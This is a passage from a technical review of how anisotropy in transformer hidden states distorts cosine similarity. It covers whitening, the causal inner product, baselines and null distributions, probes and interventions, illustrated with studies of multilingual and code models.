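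Parts of a transformer have the same freedom. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that in standard dot-product attention, one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and a compensating one to the keys without changing the model's outputs. The outputs therefore don't determine the cosine between two queries. The residual stream is more constrained, because RMSNorm divides by the length of the state, and stretching one coordinate would change that length. After the final normalisation, however, models without weight tying have this freedom again. One can triple a learned factor of that normalisation and divide the matching coordinate of every output embedding by three, which changes the cosines between final states but leaves every prediction the same.

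Whitening avoids this problem. If every state h becomes Ah + t for an invertible matrix A and a constant vector t, then x becomes Ax and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so

$$(Ax)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Ax')=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x'$$

Whitened cosines are the same in any linear coordinate system. Standardised cosines stay the same when individual coordinates are rescaled but can change under rotation, while centred cosines stay the same under rotation but can change under rescaling. However, whitening discards all differences in variance, including any that reflect how important a direction is to the model.

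#### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose M from the model's outputs in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Let λ be a final hidden state and γ(y) the output embedding of token y. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the idea as a pair of changes:

$$g(y)=A\,(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma),\qquad \ell=A^{-\top}\lambda$$

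The new dot product is ℓ·g(y) = λ·γ(y) − λ·γ̄. The last term is the same for every token, so softmax ignores it, and the predictions are the same for any invertible A. Park and colleagues want a choice of A that puts the directions of concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, at right angles. Under their assumptions, A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) does this, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings over the whole vocabulary. Two output vectors then have the inner product γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, and two hidden states have

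$$\ell\cdot\ell'=\lambda^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda'$$

The right-hand side is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the scores that the two states give each token. The causal cosine of two hidden states is therefore the correlation between their next-token scores, and it is high when both states give high scores to the same tokens.

The causal inner product whitens the output vectors, which rescales the hidden states very differently from whitening the hidden states themselves. Suppose that along one coordinate the hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 and the output vectors have a standard deviation of 2. Whitening the hidden states divides this coordinate by 10, but the causal inner product multiplies it by 2. If the output vectors had a standard deviation of 0.01 there, the causal inner product would shrink the coordinate a hundredfold, because the coordinate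 would hardly affect which token comes next. This is appropriate for a model like XLNet, where the coordinate that dominated the cosines barely affected predictions.

The causal inner product does not subtract the mean hidden state. Common words get high scores in most contexts, so unrelated states can still have a high causal cosine. The argument for it also covers only the final layer's states, because the model doesn't multiply earlier layers' states directly by the output embeddings.

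#### Covariance-adjusted probes

According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the causal inner product unifies the geometry of probing and steering. Yao and colleagues explain why the two need unifying. If an invertible matrix A maps every state h to Ah, a difference in means v becomes Av, but a readout w, such as the weights of a classifier, must become A⁻ᵀw to keep its output w·h the same. A direction to add to a state and a direction to read from it are therefore different kinds of object, although both are lists of d numbers. Projecting onto a difference in means uses the first kind as if it were the second, so the result depends on the coordinate system.

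In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark use a probe that makes the conversion. They multiply the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_w within the groups, computed after subtracting each group's own mean:

$$w=\Sigma_w^{-1}v$$

Suppose the concept shifts one coordinate by 2, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A second coordinate, with a standard deviation of 10, also differs by 2 because the two sets of texts were slightly unbalanced. The difference in means is v = (2, 2), and if the values are normally distributed, projecting onto it gives an AUROC of only 0.61. The adjusted direction, w = (2, 0.02), gives the noisy coordinate almost no weight and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

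Whitening with the total covariance can shrink the concept, but this adjustment does not, because Σ_w excludes the difference between the groups. The adjustment requires labels, and w·h still contains the offset w·μ. Marks and Tegmark apply it only to data similar to what it was fitted on, since the noise in a new kind of text may have a different covariance. They use v, without the adjustment, for steering.

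### Whether anisotropy does harm

Correcting anisotropy takes work, and there is good evidence that models often do not benefit. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, added three corrections to models while fine-tuning them. Two were training penalties, on the cosines between output embeddings and on how unevenly those embeddings spread (spectrum control). The third was the flow method of Li and colleagues. Each score is the mean of three runs:

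| Task and model | Uncorrected | Cosine penalty | Spectrum control | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B), BERT | 80.9 | 78.2 | Failed | 78.9 |
| Question answering (QNLI), BERT | 88.8 | 89.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| Grammatical acceptability, BERT | 53.2 | 46.9 | 0 | 51.2 |
| English–Romanian translation, M-BART | 26.2 | 26.1 | 22.9 | – |
| German–English translation, M-BART | 22.8 | 23.0 | 16.3 | – |
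| Summarisation, BART | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.4 | – |

Flow lowered nine of BERT's ten scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and made training about four times slower. In roughly 100 GLUE comparisons across three models, only two improvements were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. In translation, spectrum control raised an isotropy measure for the output embeddings from 0.88 or 0.89 to 1.00, but translation quality fell by three to six points. Ding and colleagues therefore advise against using isotropy calibration to improve performance.

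Three runs per score may be too few to detect small gains. Spectrum control sometimes made BERT give the same answer to every input. This suggests that the penalty disrupted training, not that isotropy itself is harmful. Still, these results give no evidence that a fine-tuned model needs correcting for anisotropy.

This doesn't conflict with the earlier gains on STS-B, where Li and colleagues left BERT frozen and used the cosine itself as the prediction. In that test, flow raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.18. Ding and colleagues instead trained BERT on rated pairs, and flow lowered the score by two points. A model trained on labels can learn to compensate for a common mean, but computing a cosine directly from frozen states involves no such learning. Good task performance therefore does not show that the cosine is a valid measure of similarity.

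In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) reach a similar conclusion for clustering. They applied several transformations to text representations, compared the change in isotropy with the quality of the resulting clusters, and found that anisotropy had limited impact. This is expected when the anisotropy comes from a common mean, because clustering depends on which texts are closer together than others, and a shared offset need not change that. Clustering can therefore succeed even when a cosine of 0.9 between two texts is uninformative.

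Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, so enforcing it works against linear classification. The earlier cloud with 100 coordinates shows this conflict. Its first coordinate was +10 or −10, and the others had a variance of 1. Standardisation looked like an improvement there because the first coordinate was a nuisance. If that coordinate instead records whether a statement is true, the raw cosines are about +0.50 for two statements with the same truth value and −0.50 for two with different ones. After standardisation they average +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the AUROC for telling the two kinds of pair apart falls from 1 to about 0.56.

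A classifier that reads the first coordinate still works perfectly on the standardised states, so the information remains, but the cosine no longer shows it. The mean and covariance alone cannot determine whether a dominant direction is a nuisance or the most important thing the model represents. Coskun and colleagues found the latter in current decoders, where evening out the variance lowered accuracy. Their intervention changed the model's later computations, whereas standardising a saved copy of the states harms only the measurement.

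### How a correction can mislead

Every correction except ranking depends on a reference sample. Li and colleagues' results with the last two layers of BERT show how much the choice can matter. They fitted BERT-flow either to the sentences of the test dataset, without their ratings, or to about a million sentence pairs written for logical inference:

| Test dataset | Uncorrected | Fitted to inference sentences | Fitted to test sentences |
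|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| SICK-R | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

On STS-B, the correction helped only when fitted to the test sentences. On SICK-R, fitting it to the test sentences gave slightly worse results than no correction. Li and colleagues suggest that SICK-R is closer to the inference sentences because its creators collected it partly for inference. A correction fitted to general web text may therefore do little for chat messages, or make their cosines worse.

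Removing top principal components also risks deleting the concept itself. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the top two principal components of simple statements separated true from false. Removing the top 1% of components computed on those statements would therefore delete most of what a truth probe detects. Mu and Viswanath instead computed their components over a whole vocabulary, and Sofroniew and colleagues computed theirs on emotionally neutral text. Such components are safer to remove but can still contain part of the concept, so it is worth repeating the analysis without the removal, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

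The size of a coordinate's variance can also be informative. Sajjad and colleagues otherwise recommend standardisation as a first step, but warn that it removes this information, which is useful for finding out which coordinates are important in the model.

Whitening needs far more data than centring. With fewer states than dimensions, some directions have no measured variance, so whitening would divide by zero. Having more states than dimensions is not enough either. Take 16,384 states from a perfectly isotropic cloud in 4,096 dimensions, where the true variance is 1 in every direction. By a standard result on random matrices, the measured variances along the principal components run from about

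$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2=0.25 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2=2.25$$

Whitening rescales the states to correct for this sampling error as if it were real variation. Afterwards, new states from the same cloud have a variance of about 4 along some directions and 0.44 along others, so whitening has created anisotropy where there was none. With 100 states per dimension, or about 410,000 in all, the measured variances run from 0.81 to 1.21 and the distortion is small. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so in practice even more states are needed.

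## Baselines, null distributions and alternative measures

Centring and whitening change the hidden states before comparison. Researchers can also leave the states unchanged and estimate what values unrelated states would give, or choose a measure that depends less on the common mean and a few high-variance directions.

### The random-pair baseline

Subtracting the average cosine of random pairs, as Ethayarajh did, removes the offset but leaves the differences compressed. Dividing by one minus the baseline undoes the compression too. If s is the cosine between two states and b is the random-pair baseline at that layer, the normalised similarity is

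$$\tilde s=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

After normalisation, unrelated pairs average 0 and identical states still have a similarity of 1. If the varying parts of the states have equal length and are orthogonal to the common mean, the normalised similarity equals the cosine similarity after centring.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, apply this normalisation to questions that mix two languages, such as an English question with a book title in Korean. They ask whether the model's state for the mixed question lies closer to its state for the all-English version or for the all-Korean version. They average the states of the question's tokens and estimate b from random pairs of English questions with different answers. Their score, the anchor bias, is the difference between the two normalised similarities:

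$$\frac{s_E-b}{1-b}-\frac{s_K-b}{1-b}=\frac{s_E-s_K}{1-b}$$

Here s_E is the cosine with the English version and s_K is the cosine with the Korean one. The subtracted baseline cancels, so normalising only multiplies the raw difference, by 10 when b is 0.90 and by 100 when b is 0.99. Park and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate differences in early layers where b is close to 1. They therefore plot raw differences to compare layers, and use normalised differences averaged over the upper half of the layers to compare models.

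Across ten models, the anchor bias averaged +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. Compared with all-English questions, the models' scores for overlap with the reference answer fell by 6.2 points when the grammar came from the other language and by 3.5 points when it was English. The gap in anchor bias remained when both kinds of question had a similar share of English tokens, so that share does not explain the gap.

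The baseline comes from pairs of English questions, and some of the values show that it does not fit every pair. For questions with the other language's grammar, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had an anchor bias of −1.01. Normalised similarity cannot exceed 1, so the similarity to the English version must have averaged below zero. That would make the mixed questions less similar to their English translations than unrelated English questions are to each other. More likely, the baseline is too high for pairs that cross languages.

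A baseline from unrelated questions in the same two languages would fit better, but it would change what the score measures, because it would remove everything that depends only on language and leave the similarity that comes from the content. Park and colleagues want to measure the pull of a language, so they have a reason to keep that part. But their score could then be strongly negative even if the state contained nothing about the particular question.

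A single average also can't correct for anything that differs between pairs at the same layer. Diera and colleagues found that in some code models, a programming language's similarity to English problem descriptions closely followed the average length of its solutions, which was about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. The rank correlation reached an absolute value of 0.96 at one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.88 in CodeLlama, but stayed at or below 0.23 in StarEncoder. Subtracting the same baseline from every cosine doesn't change the order of the languages, so it doesn't change these correlations.

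Diera and colleagues use the random-pair cosine only to diagnose anisotropy. They centre the states and limit programs to 200 to 800 characters, which reduces the ratio of the longest to the shortest average program length across languages from about six to 1.6. With both controls, they find groups of similar programming languages but no single language at the centre. Matching programs by character count still controls for length only roughly, because the average of a program's hidden states depends on its number of tokens.

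### Why an isotropic null distribution is too lenient

A baseline gives the average cosine between unrelated vectors, but judging whether a particular cosine is unusual also requires the standard deviation of those cosines. For isotropic vectors in d dimensions, it is 1/√d. Uneven variance across directions makes it larger, so assuming 1/√d can make chance similarities look significant.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* works through such a case. In five of the seven model families it examines, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the update that one layer adds to a token tends to point partly against the update from the layer before. The average cosine between adjacent updates is about −0.2, and the paper counts any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. It compares this threshold for Llama 3.1 8B with two null distributions:

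| Null distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Position of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in 4,096 dimensions | 0 | 0.016 | 6.4 deviations below the mean |
| Updates of adjacent layers on different tokens | −0.004 | 0.033 | 2.9 deviations below the mean |

The second null keeps the directions in which each layer's updates tend to point but removes any dependence between the two updates. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, about 1.6 in 1,000 unrelated pairs fall below −0.1. For 100,000 tokens and the 16 pairs of adjacent layers in the null sample, that rate would produce about 2,600 false corrections, whereas the isotropic null predicts practically none.

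The main finding holds under the stricter null. Typical corrections have cosines between −0.15 and −0.25, about 4.5 to 7.5 standard deviations below the mean. The cosines on matching tokens also form two groups, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, which a chance spread around zero would not produce.

Shuffling tokens removes every relation between two updates on the same token, including those that don't come from one layer responding to the other. Suppose one layer adds a vector u to numbers and −u to words, while the next adds −u to numbers and u to words, and both respond only to the type of token. The updates are opposite on every token, although the second layer has not responded to the first. If the two types are equally common, the cosine over shuffled tokens averages zero, so the true pairs, with a cosine of −1, look as if the second layer is correcting the first. Shuffling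 only among tokens of the same type would leave the cosines negative, which would show that token type accounts for them. The paper cautions that neither null establishes causation. Both assume that the layers are independent, yet each layer reads a stream that contains the previous layer's update.

### Null distributions for a concept direction

A concept direction also needs a baseline, since almost any direction separates two small sets of texts to some extent. The easiest control is a random direction of the same length. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such a direction has on average only 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length in the top 100 principal components. If those components hold 80% of the variance, projections onto a direction inside their subspace have on average about 33 times the variance of projections onto a random direction. A concept direction can therefore separate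 the texts better than a random one merely because it lies where the states vary most.

Drawing the controls from the top principal components removes that advantage. A smoother version matches the whole covariance matrix Σ. One draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and uses

$$v_0=\Sigma^{1/2}z$$

scaled to the length of the concept direction. These controls prefer high-variance directions in the same way as differences between random states do, without a cut-off at 100 components.

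Neither control uses the labels. With paired texts, one can instead swap "with the concept" and "without it" at random within each pair and recompute the difference in means. This keeps the texts, the lengths of the differences and their covariance around zero. Suppose each of n pairs differs by the same vector δ plus independent noise of root-mean-square length s. The average squared lengths are

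$$\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\frac{s^2}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_{\mathrm{swap}}\|^2=\frac{\|\delta\|^2+s^2}{n}$$

With 100 pairs, a consistent difference of length 2 and noise of length 10, the real direction has a length of about 2.2 and the swapped ones about 1.0. This shows that the pairs differ consistently, but not how they differ. If the texts with the concept are also more polite, a politeness vector of length 2 gives the same numbers without any contribution from the concept. Even this control, which is the closest to the data, can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it. Distinguishing them requires texts in which one occurs without the other.

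### A null distribution weighted by the data

Some measures have a high chance level even in an isotropic space. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare attention heads in a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each head reads from a limited part of the residual stream and writes to another. To test whether two heads read from the same part, they form M = WᵀW from each head's combined value and output matrix W and compute a cosine between the matrices:

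$$S(M_a,M_b)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M_aM_b)}{\|M_a\|_F\,\|M_b\|_F}$$

The subscript F denotes the length of a matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The numerator equals the squared length of W_aW_bᵀ, so the similarity can never be negative and its chance level lies above zero. For heads with k dimensions in a stream of width d, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the approximate average for random matrices:

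$$\mathbb{E}\,S\approx\frac{k}{d+k+1}$$

In their model k is 128 and d is 768, which gives 0.143. A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value.

This null treats all directions in the stream as equally important, although the hidden states vary mostly along some of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore weight each head's matrix by the variation in the data. They subtract the mean state, find the principal components, and scale each component by its spread. They apply the same weights to the random matrices, so that the null includes the anisotropy of the stream. They have no exact formula for this case and simulate it, but extending their approximation gives

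$$\mathbb{E}\,S\approx\frac{k}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}+k+1}$$

where d_eff is the effective dimension of the states. If it were 100 instead of 768, the chance level would rise from 0.143 to 0.56. A weighted similarity of 0.40 would then be nearly three times the isotropic value and yet lower than expected for unrelated heads.

The heads that help attend to the previous token overlapped little more than expected by chance under the weighted null. The parts they read from were about as similar as random ones, or slightly less similar, and the parts they wrote to were about as similar as random ones, or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence weak. The comparison concerns weight matrices, but the same reasoning applies to any similarity measure that gives more weight to directions where hidden states vary more.

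### Four measures of sharing between languages

Holmström and colleagues compare four alternative measures meant to show how similarly a multilingual model represents different languages. They apply all four to their 21 models, which come from five families and have between 125 million and 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 sentences in each of the ten languages.

Two of the measures compare the hidden states of a sentence and its translation, averaged over tokens. Let X be the matrix of averaged states in one language, with one row per sentence, and let Y be the corresponding matrix for the translations.

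Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in the other. After centring each column of X and Y, it computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Average neuron correlation treats each coordinate as a neuron. It correlates the coordinate's values on the sentences with its values on their translations, ignores the sign, and averages over coordinates:

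$$\mathrm{ANC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\rho(X_{:,j},Y_{:,j})\right|$$

The other two measures use the states of single tokens, 10,000 per language. The mixture-model measure keeps enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance and fits one Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens. Its score λ is the share of tokens that are more probable under some other language's distribution than under their own. A high λ is supposed to mean that the languages share their space.

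Neighbour overlap, which the authors call interlingual local overlap, works in the full space. It finds the five nearest neighbours of every token by cosine similarity. For each language a, B_a is the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and C_a is the share of the other nine languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one token. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over languages:

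$$\mathrm{ILO}_a=\frac{2B_aC_a}{B_a+C_a}$$

The measures give the most conflicting results for XGLM, a family of models trained on 30 languages. The transfer score in this table is the model's average score on five tasks in languages other than English, after fine-tuning only on English examples.

| Model | Mixture model | Neighbour overlap | CKA | Neuron correlation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
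| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

According to the mixture model, XGLM-4.5B shares as little between languages as OPT-6.7B, whose training text is mostly English. But XGLM transfers much better across languages, and neighbour overlap and neuron correlation both distinguish the two models.

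Across all 21 models, the measures differ widely in how well they track transfer:

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Mixture model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
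| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from another null distribution. Models in the same family share an architecture and training data, so a measure could correlate with transfer only because both differ between families. Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times within each family and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one. Only neighbour overlap passes this test at the 5% level. Neuron correlation could still be a good measure, but the evidence for it comes from differences between families.

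The type of input does not explain the ranking. CKA and neuron correlation both use the same averaged states, and the other two measures both use the same tokens, but in each pair only one measure tracks transfer well.

### What each measure gives by chance

The mixture-model score λ is the error rate of a classifier that assigns each token to the most probable language. If the retained components carried no information about language, the classifier would be right for one token in ten, so the chance level of λ is 0.90. Qwen3-8B scores 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B scores 0.89. These values look like almost complete sharing, but a subspace unrelated to language would also produce them.

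The probes that Holmström and colleagues trained confirm this. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, in this case which of ten languages a state came from. At each layer, they trained one probe on the full state, one on the components that cover 98% of the variance, and one on everything outside those components. They tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the data.

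At layers with high λ, the probe on the top components did no better than chance (10%), while the probe on the remaining directions reached 96–99% accuracy. This happened in BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, every Qwen3 model and SmolLM3, but not in OPT or XGLM, where the top components retained the information about language.

In the Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, only two components cover 98% of the variance at the layer where λ peaks. The mixture model therefore discards nearly all directions, including those that distinguish the languages, so it cannot tell the languages apart, and this is counted as sharing. For XGLM-4.5B, it keeps 1,702 components at the layer where neighbour overlap peaks and can tell the languages apart, which is counted as no sharing. This suggests that λ mostly measures how concentrated the variance is.

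Holmström and colleagues say that language identity is "relocated" to the discarded directions, but the probe results could also arise if information about language stayed where it was while two other directions grew until they dominated the variance. A few first-token states with extremely large norms could have this effect, so repeating the analysis without first tokens would help decide between the explanations.

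Holmström and colleagues attribute the failure of CKA to the shared direction of the narrow cone, but a constant offset cannot cause it, because their formula removes any such offset by centring the states first. Uneven variance is one possible cause. If a single coordinate dominates the variance in both languages, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between that coordinate's values on the two sets of sentences, and the other coordinates have little effect.

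The number of sentences may matter as well. The approximation for random attention heads can be adapted to CKA. For n unrelated sentence pairs and states with effective dimension d_eff in both languages, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n+d_{\mathrm{eff}}+1}$$

With 1,012 sentences, the chance level of CKA is 0.002 if the effective dimension is 2, but 0.50 if it is 1,000. A model whose variance is spread over many dimensions can therefore have a high CKA without any sharing between languages. This could partly explain why OPT-6.7B scores 0.58, nearly as high as Qwen3-8B at 0.63. Pairing each sentence with the translation of a different sentence would measure the chance level directly.

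Neuron correlation largely avoids both problems. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so coordinates with larger values don't count more. For unrelated sentences, its expected value is about 0.8/√n, or 0.025 for 1,012 sentences. Even OPT's 0.35 is far above that, although names, numbers and sentence lengths that match across translations could account for some of it.

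Neighbour overlap depends only on which tokens are closest, and a common mean does not necessarily change that order. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean state and repeated the search, each model's highest score changed by at most 0.010. When they first averaged the states over whole sentences, subtracting the mean changed this score by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in very anisotropic models such as Qwen3-14B. This is expected, because averaging over tokens strengthens the common mean relative to everything else.

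The check does not cover uneven variance, because centring does not remove it. If ordinary tokens vary strongly along two directions that contain no information about language, those directions will bring tokens from different languages close together and raise the overlap. Removing those two directions and repeating the neighbour search would test for this. Even completely random mixing would also score slightly below 1. With ten equally common languages, about 93% of tokens would have at least three other languages among their five neighbours, for a score of about 0.97.

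### How far the ranking of measures extends

Holmström and colleagues recommend neighbour overlap, together with the average random-pair cosine and the number of components that cover most of the variance. They don't present neighbour overlap as a validated measure of sharing. The 21 models come from only five families, so the comparison between families has closer to five data points than 21. Without OPT, the only family that isn't meant to be multilingual, the correlation with transfer falls from 0.90 to 0.78 for neighbour overlap and from 0.84 to 0.64 for neuron correlation.

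Neighbour overlap can also fail to track transfer within a model family. Among the five XGLM models, the largest has the best average transfer, 0.60, but the lowest neighbour overlap, 0.24. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.1. Five models are too few to say much, but overlap would not have helped someone choose between two versions of XGLM.

All the models are decoders, and all ten languages are fairly well represented in training data, so the ranking may not hold for encoders or for languages with little training data. The paper does not systematically vary the 98% threshold or the number of neighbours. It acknowledges that transfer and neighbour overlap may both depend on tokens of different languages lying close together, which would favour neighbour overlap in the comparison. More varied training data could also improve sharing and transfer separately.

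The results give no reason to think that anisotropy harms multilingual models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are among the most anisotropic, yet they transfer best across languages. Anisotropy makes some measures of sharing between languages fail, but it doesn't prevent the sharing.

### Distance or cosine

For hidden states of equal length, Euclidean distance depends only on the cosine, so the two measures rank all pairs in the same order, even though subtracting one state from another cancels their common mean. The rankings can differ only if the lengths do, so the choice of measure depends on whether length carries information about the property of interest.

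For example, let the common mean be (30, 0, 0) and take the state (30, 10, 0). State A points in exactly the same direction but is 20% longer, and state B has nearly the same length but a somewhat different varying part:

| Compared with (30, 10, 0) | Distance | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (36, 12, 0) | 6.3 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| B = (30, 9, 4) | 4.1 | 0.991 | 0.91 |

Suppose state A is a longer copy of the original hidden state, pointing in the same direction, and state B is nearer to the original but points in a different direction. Raw cosine similarity makes A the closer match, while distance makes it B. Centring also favours B, because subtracting the same mean from A, which is longer, leaves part of the mean behind. A is the better match for predicting what the next layer will do, since RMSNorm would turn A and the original state into the same input. Scaling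 all states to length 1 before centring would preserve that match.

Distance is a better measure than cosine when length is part of the signal. If a model made its states longer as it approached an answer, without changing their direction, cosines between successive states would stay at 1, while distances would reflect the change. But the residual stream also grows with depth regardless of the input, so comparing distances between layers requires dividing by the typical length at each layer. Massive activations can also make the distance between a first token and any other token hundreds of times larger than an ordinary distance.

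Neither measure removes uneven variance, so a few high-variance coordinates can dominate distances as they do cosines.

### Held-out probes and causal tests

A hidden state's similarity to a concept direction can exceed every reasonable null distribution even when the direction has no effect on the model's behavior. Probes and interventions test other claims, so they can complement a similarity measure but can't replace its null distribution.

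| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-pair baseline | Is the similarity above average for this layer? | Whether the excess is unusual |
| Shuffled or covariance-matched null | Would unrelated vectors from the same layer reach this value? | Which shared property explains it |
| Held-out probe | Can a simple classifier recover the property from new states? | Whether the model uses it |
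| Adding a direction | Can this change produce the behaviour? | Whether the model normally produces it this way |
| Removing a direction | Does the behaviour depend on this direction? | Whether other parts of the model compensated |

A probe needs to be tested on held-out examples because hidden states have so many dimensions. With 1,000 labelled states in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly. If the held-out examples are chosen at random, the test only shows that the probe works on similar texts. Holding out a whole topic or format shows whether the probe relies on something specific to the training texts.

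Probes can also correct conclusions drawn from similarities, as the language probes on the discarded components did. Those probes were 96–99% accurate outside the top two components, but this doesn't show that the model uses the remaining directions to choose its output language. It is also not known whether having so much variance in two directions helps the model work across languages. Holmström and colleagues suggest training models with Coupled Adam, which removes most of the shared shift in the embeddings, and testing whether sharing across languages changes.

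Diera and colleagues use a task that lies between a similarity measure and a probe. They learn maps from each programming language's states into the space of a third language, then test whether the mapped states can be used to find the solution to the same problem among 100 candidates, using 100 held-out problems. Ruby and Python worked best as intermediate spaces for matching English descriptions to code, but no single language stood out for matching code to code. They point out that this shows which spaces preserve the match, but doesn't show that the model itself passes through them.

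Learning what the model does requires changing something inside it, so after its comparison with null distributions, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* multiplies one layer's update by a factor and measures how the next layer's output changes. The part of that output that opposes the update grew roughly in proportion to the scaled update. This rules out the explanation that both layers only respond to the same type of token, because the token stayed the same while the correction changed.

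The correction began to weaken relative to the change beyond about twice the normal size of the update. The paper suggests this may be one reason steering often requires unusually large vectors, since the next layer could partly cancel a small addition. A weak steering effect at low strength is therefore poor evidence that a direction is irrelevant.

Park and colleagues also tested an intervention after measuring anchor bias. In the last 30% of layers, they shifted the states of a mixed-language question's non-English tokens towards the average state of its English tokens. This improved answers in every model they tested, most of all for questions that used the other language's grammar. The direction of the shift is the difference between two averages from the same input, so neither the common mean nor the random-pair baseline affects it. The improvement supports their claim that the position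 of these states matters for answering, but it does not confirm the size of the anchor bias they measured.

Interventions also need controls for anisotropy. A random vector of the same length as the concept vector is too weak a control, because most of it lies in directions along which the hidden states hardly vary. Better controls are a vector with the same length and a similar share of each principal component, or a difference in means for an unrelated concept. If these change the behaviour just as much, the effect comes from moving the state along a sensitive direction rather than from the concept.

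Removing a direction has the opposite weakness, because the behaviour may survive even if the direction normally contributes to it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* notes earlier findings of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a disabled part. One can check for this by measuring whether later layers restore the projection after it is removed. Setting the projection to zero also removes the offset that all inputs share, so the reference point matters here too.
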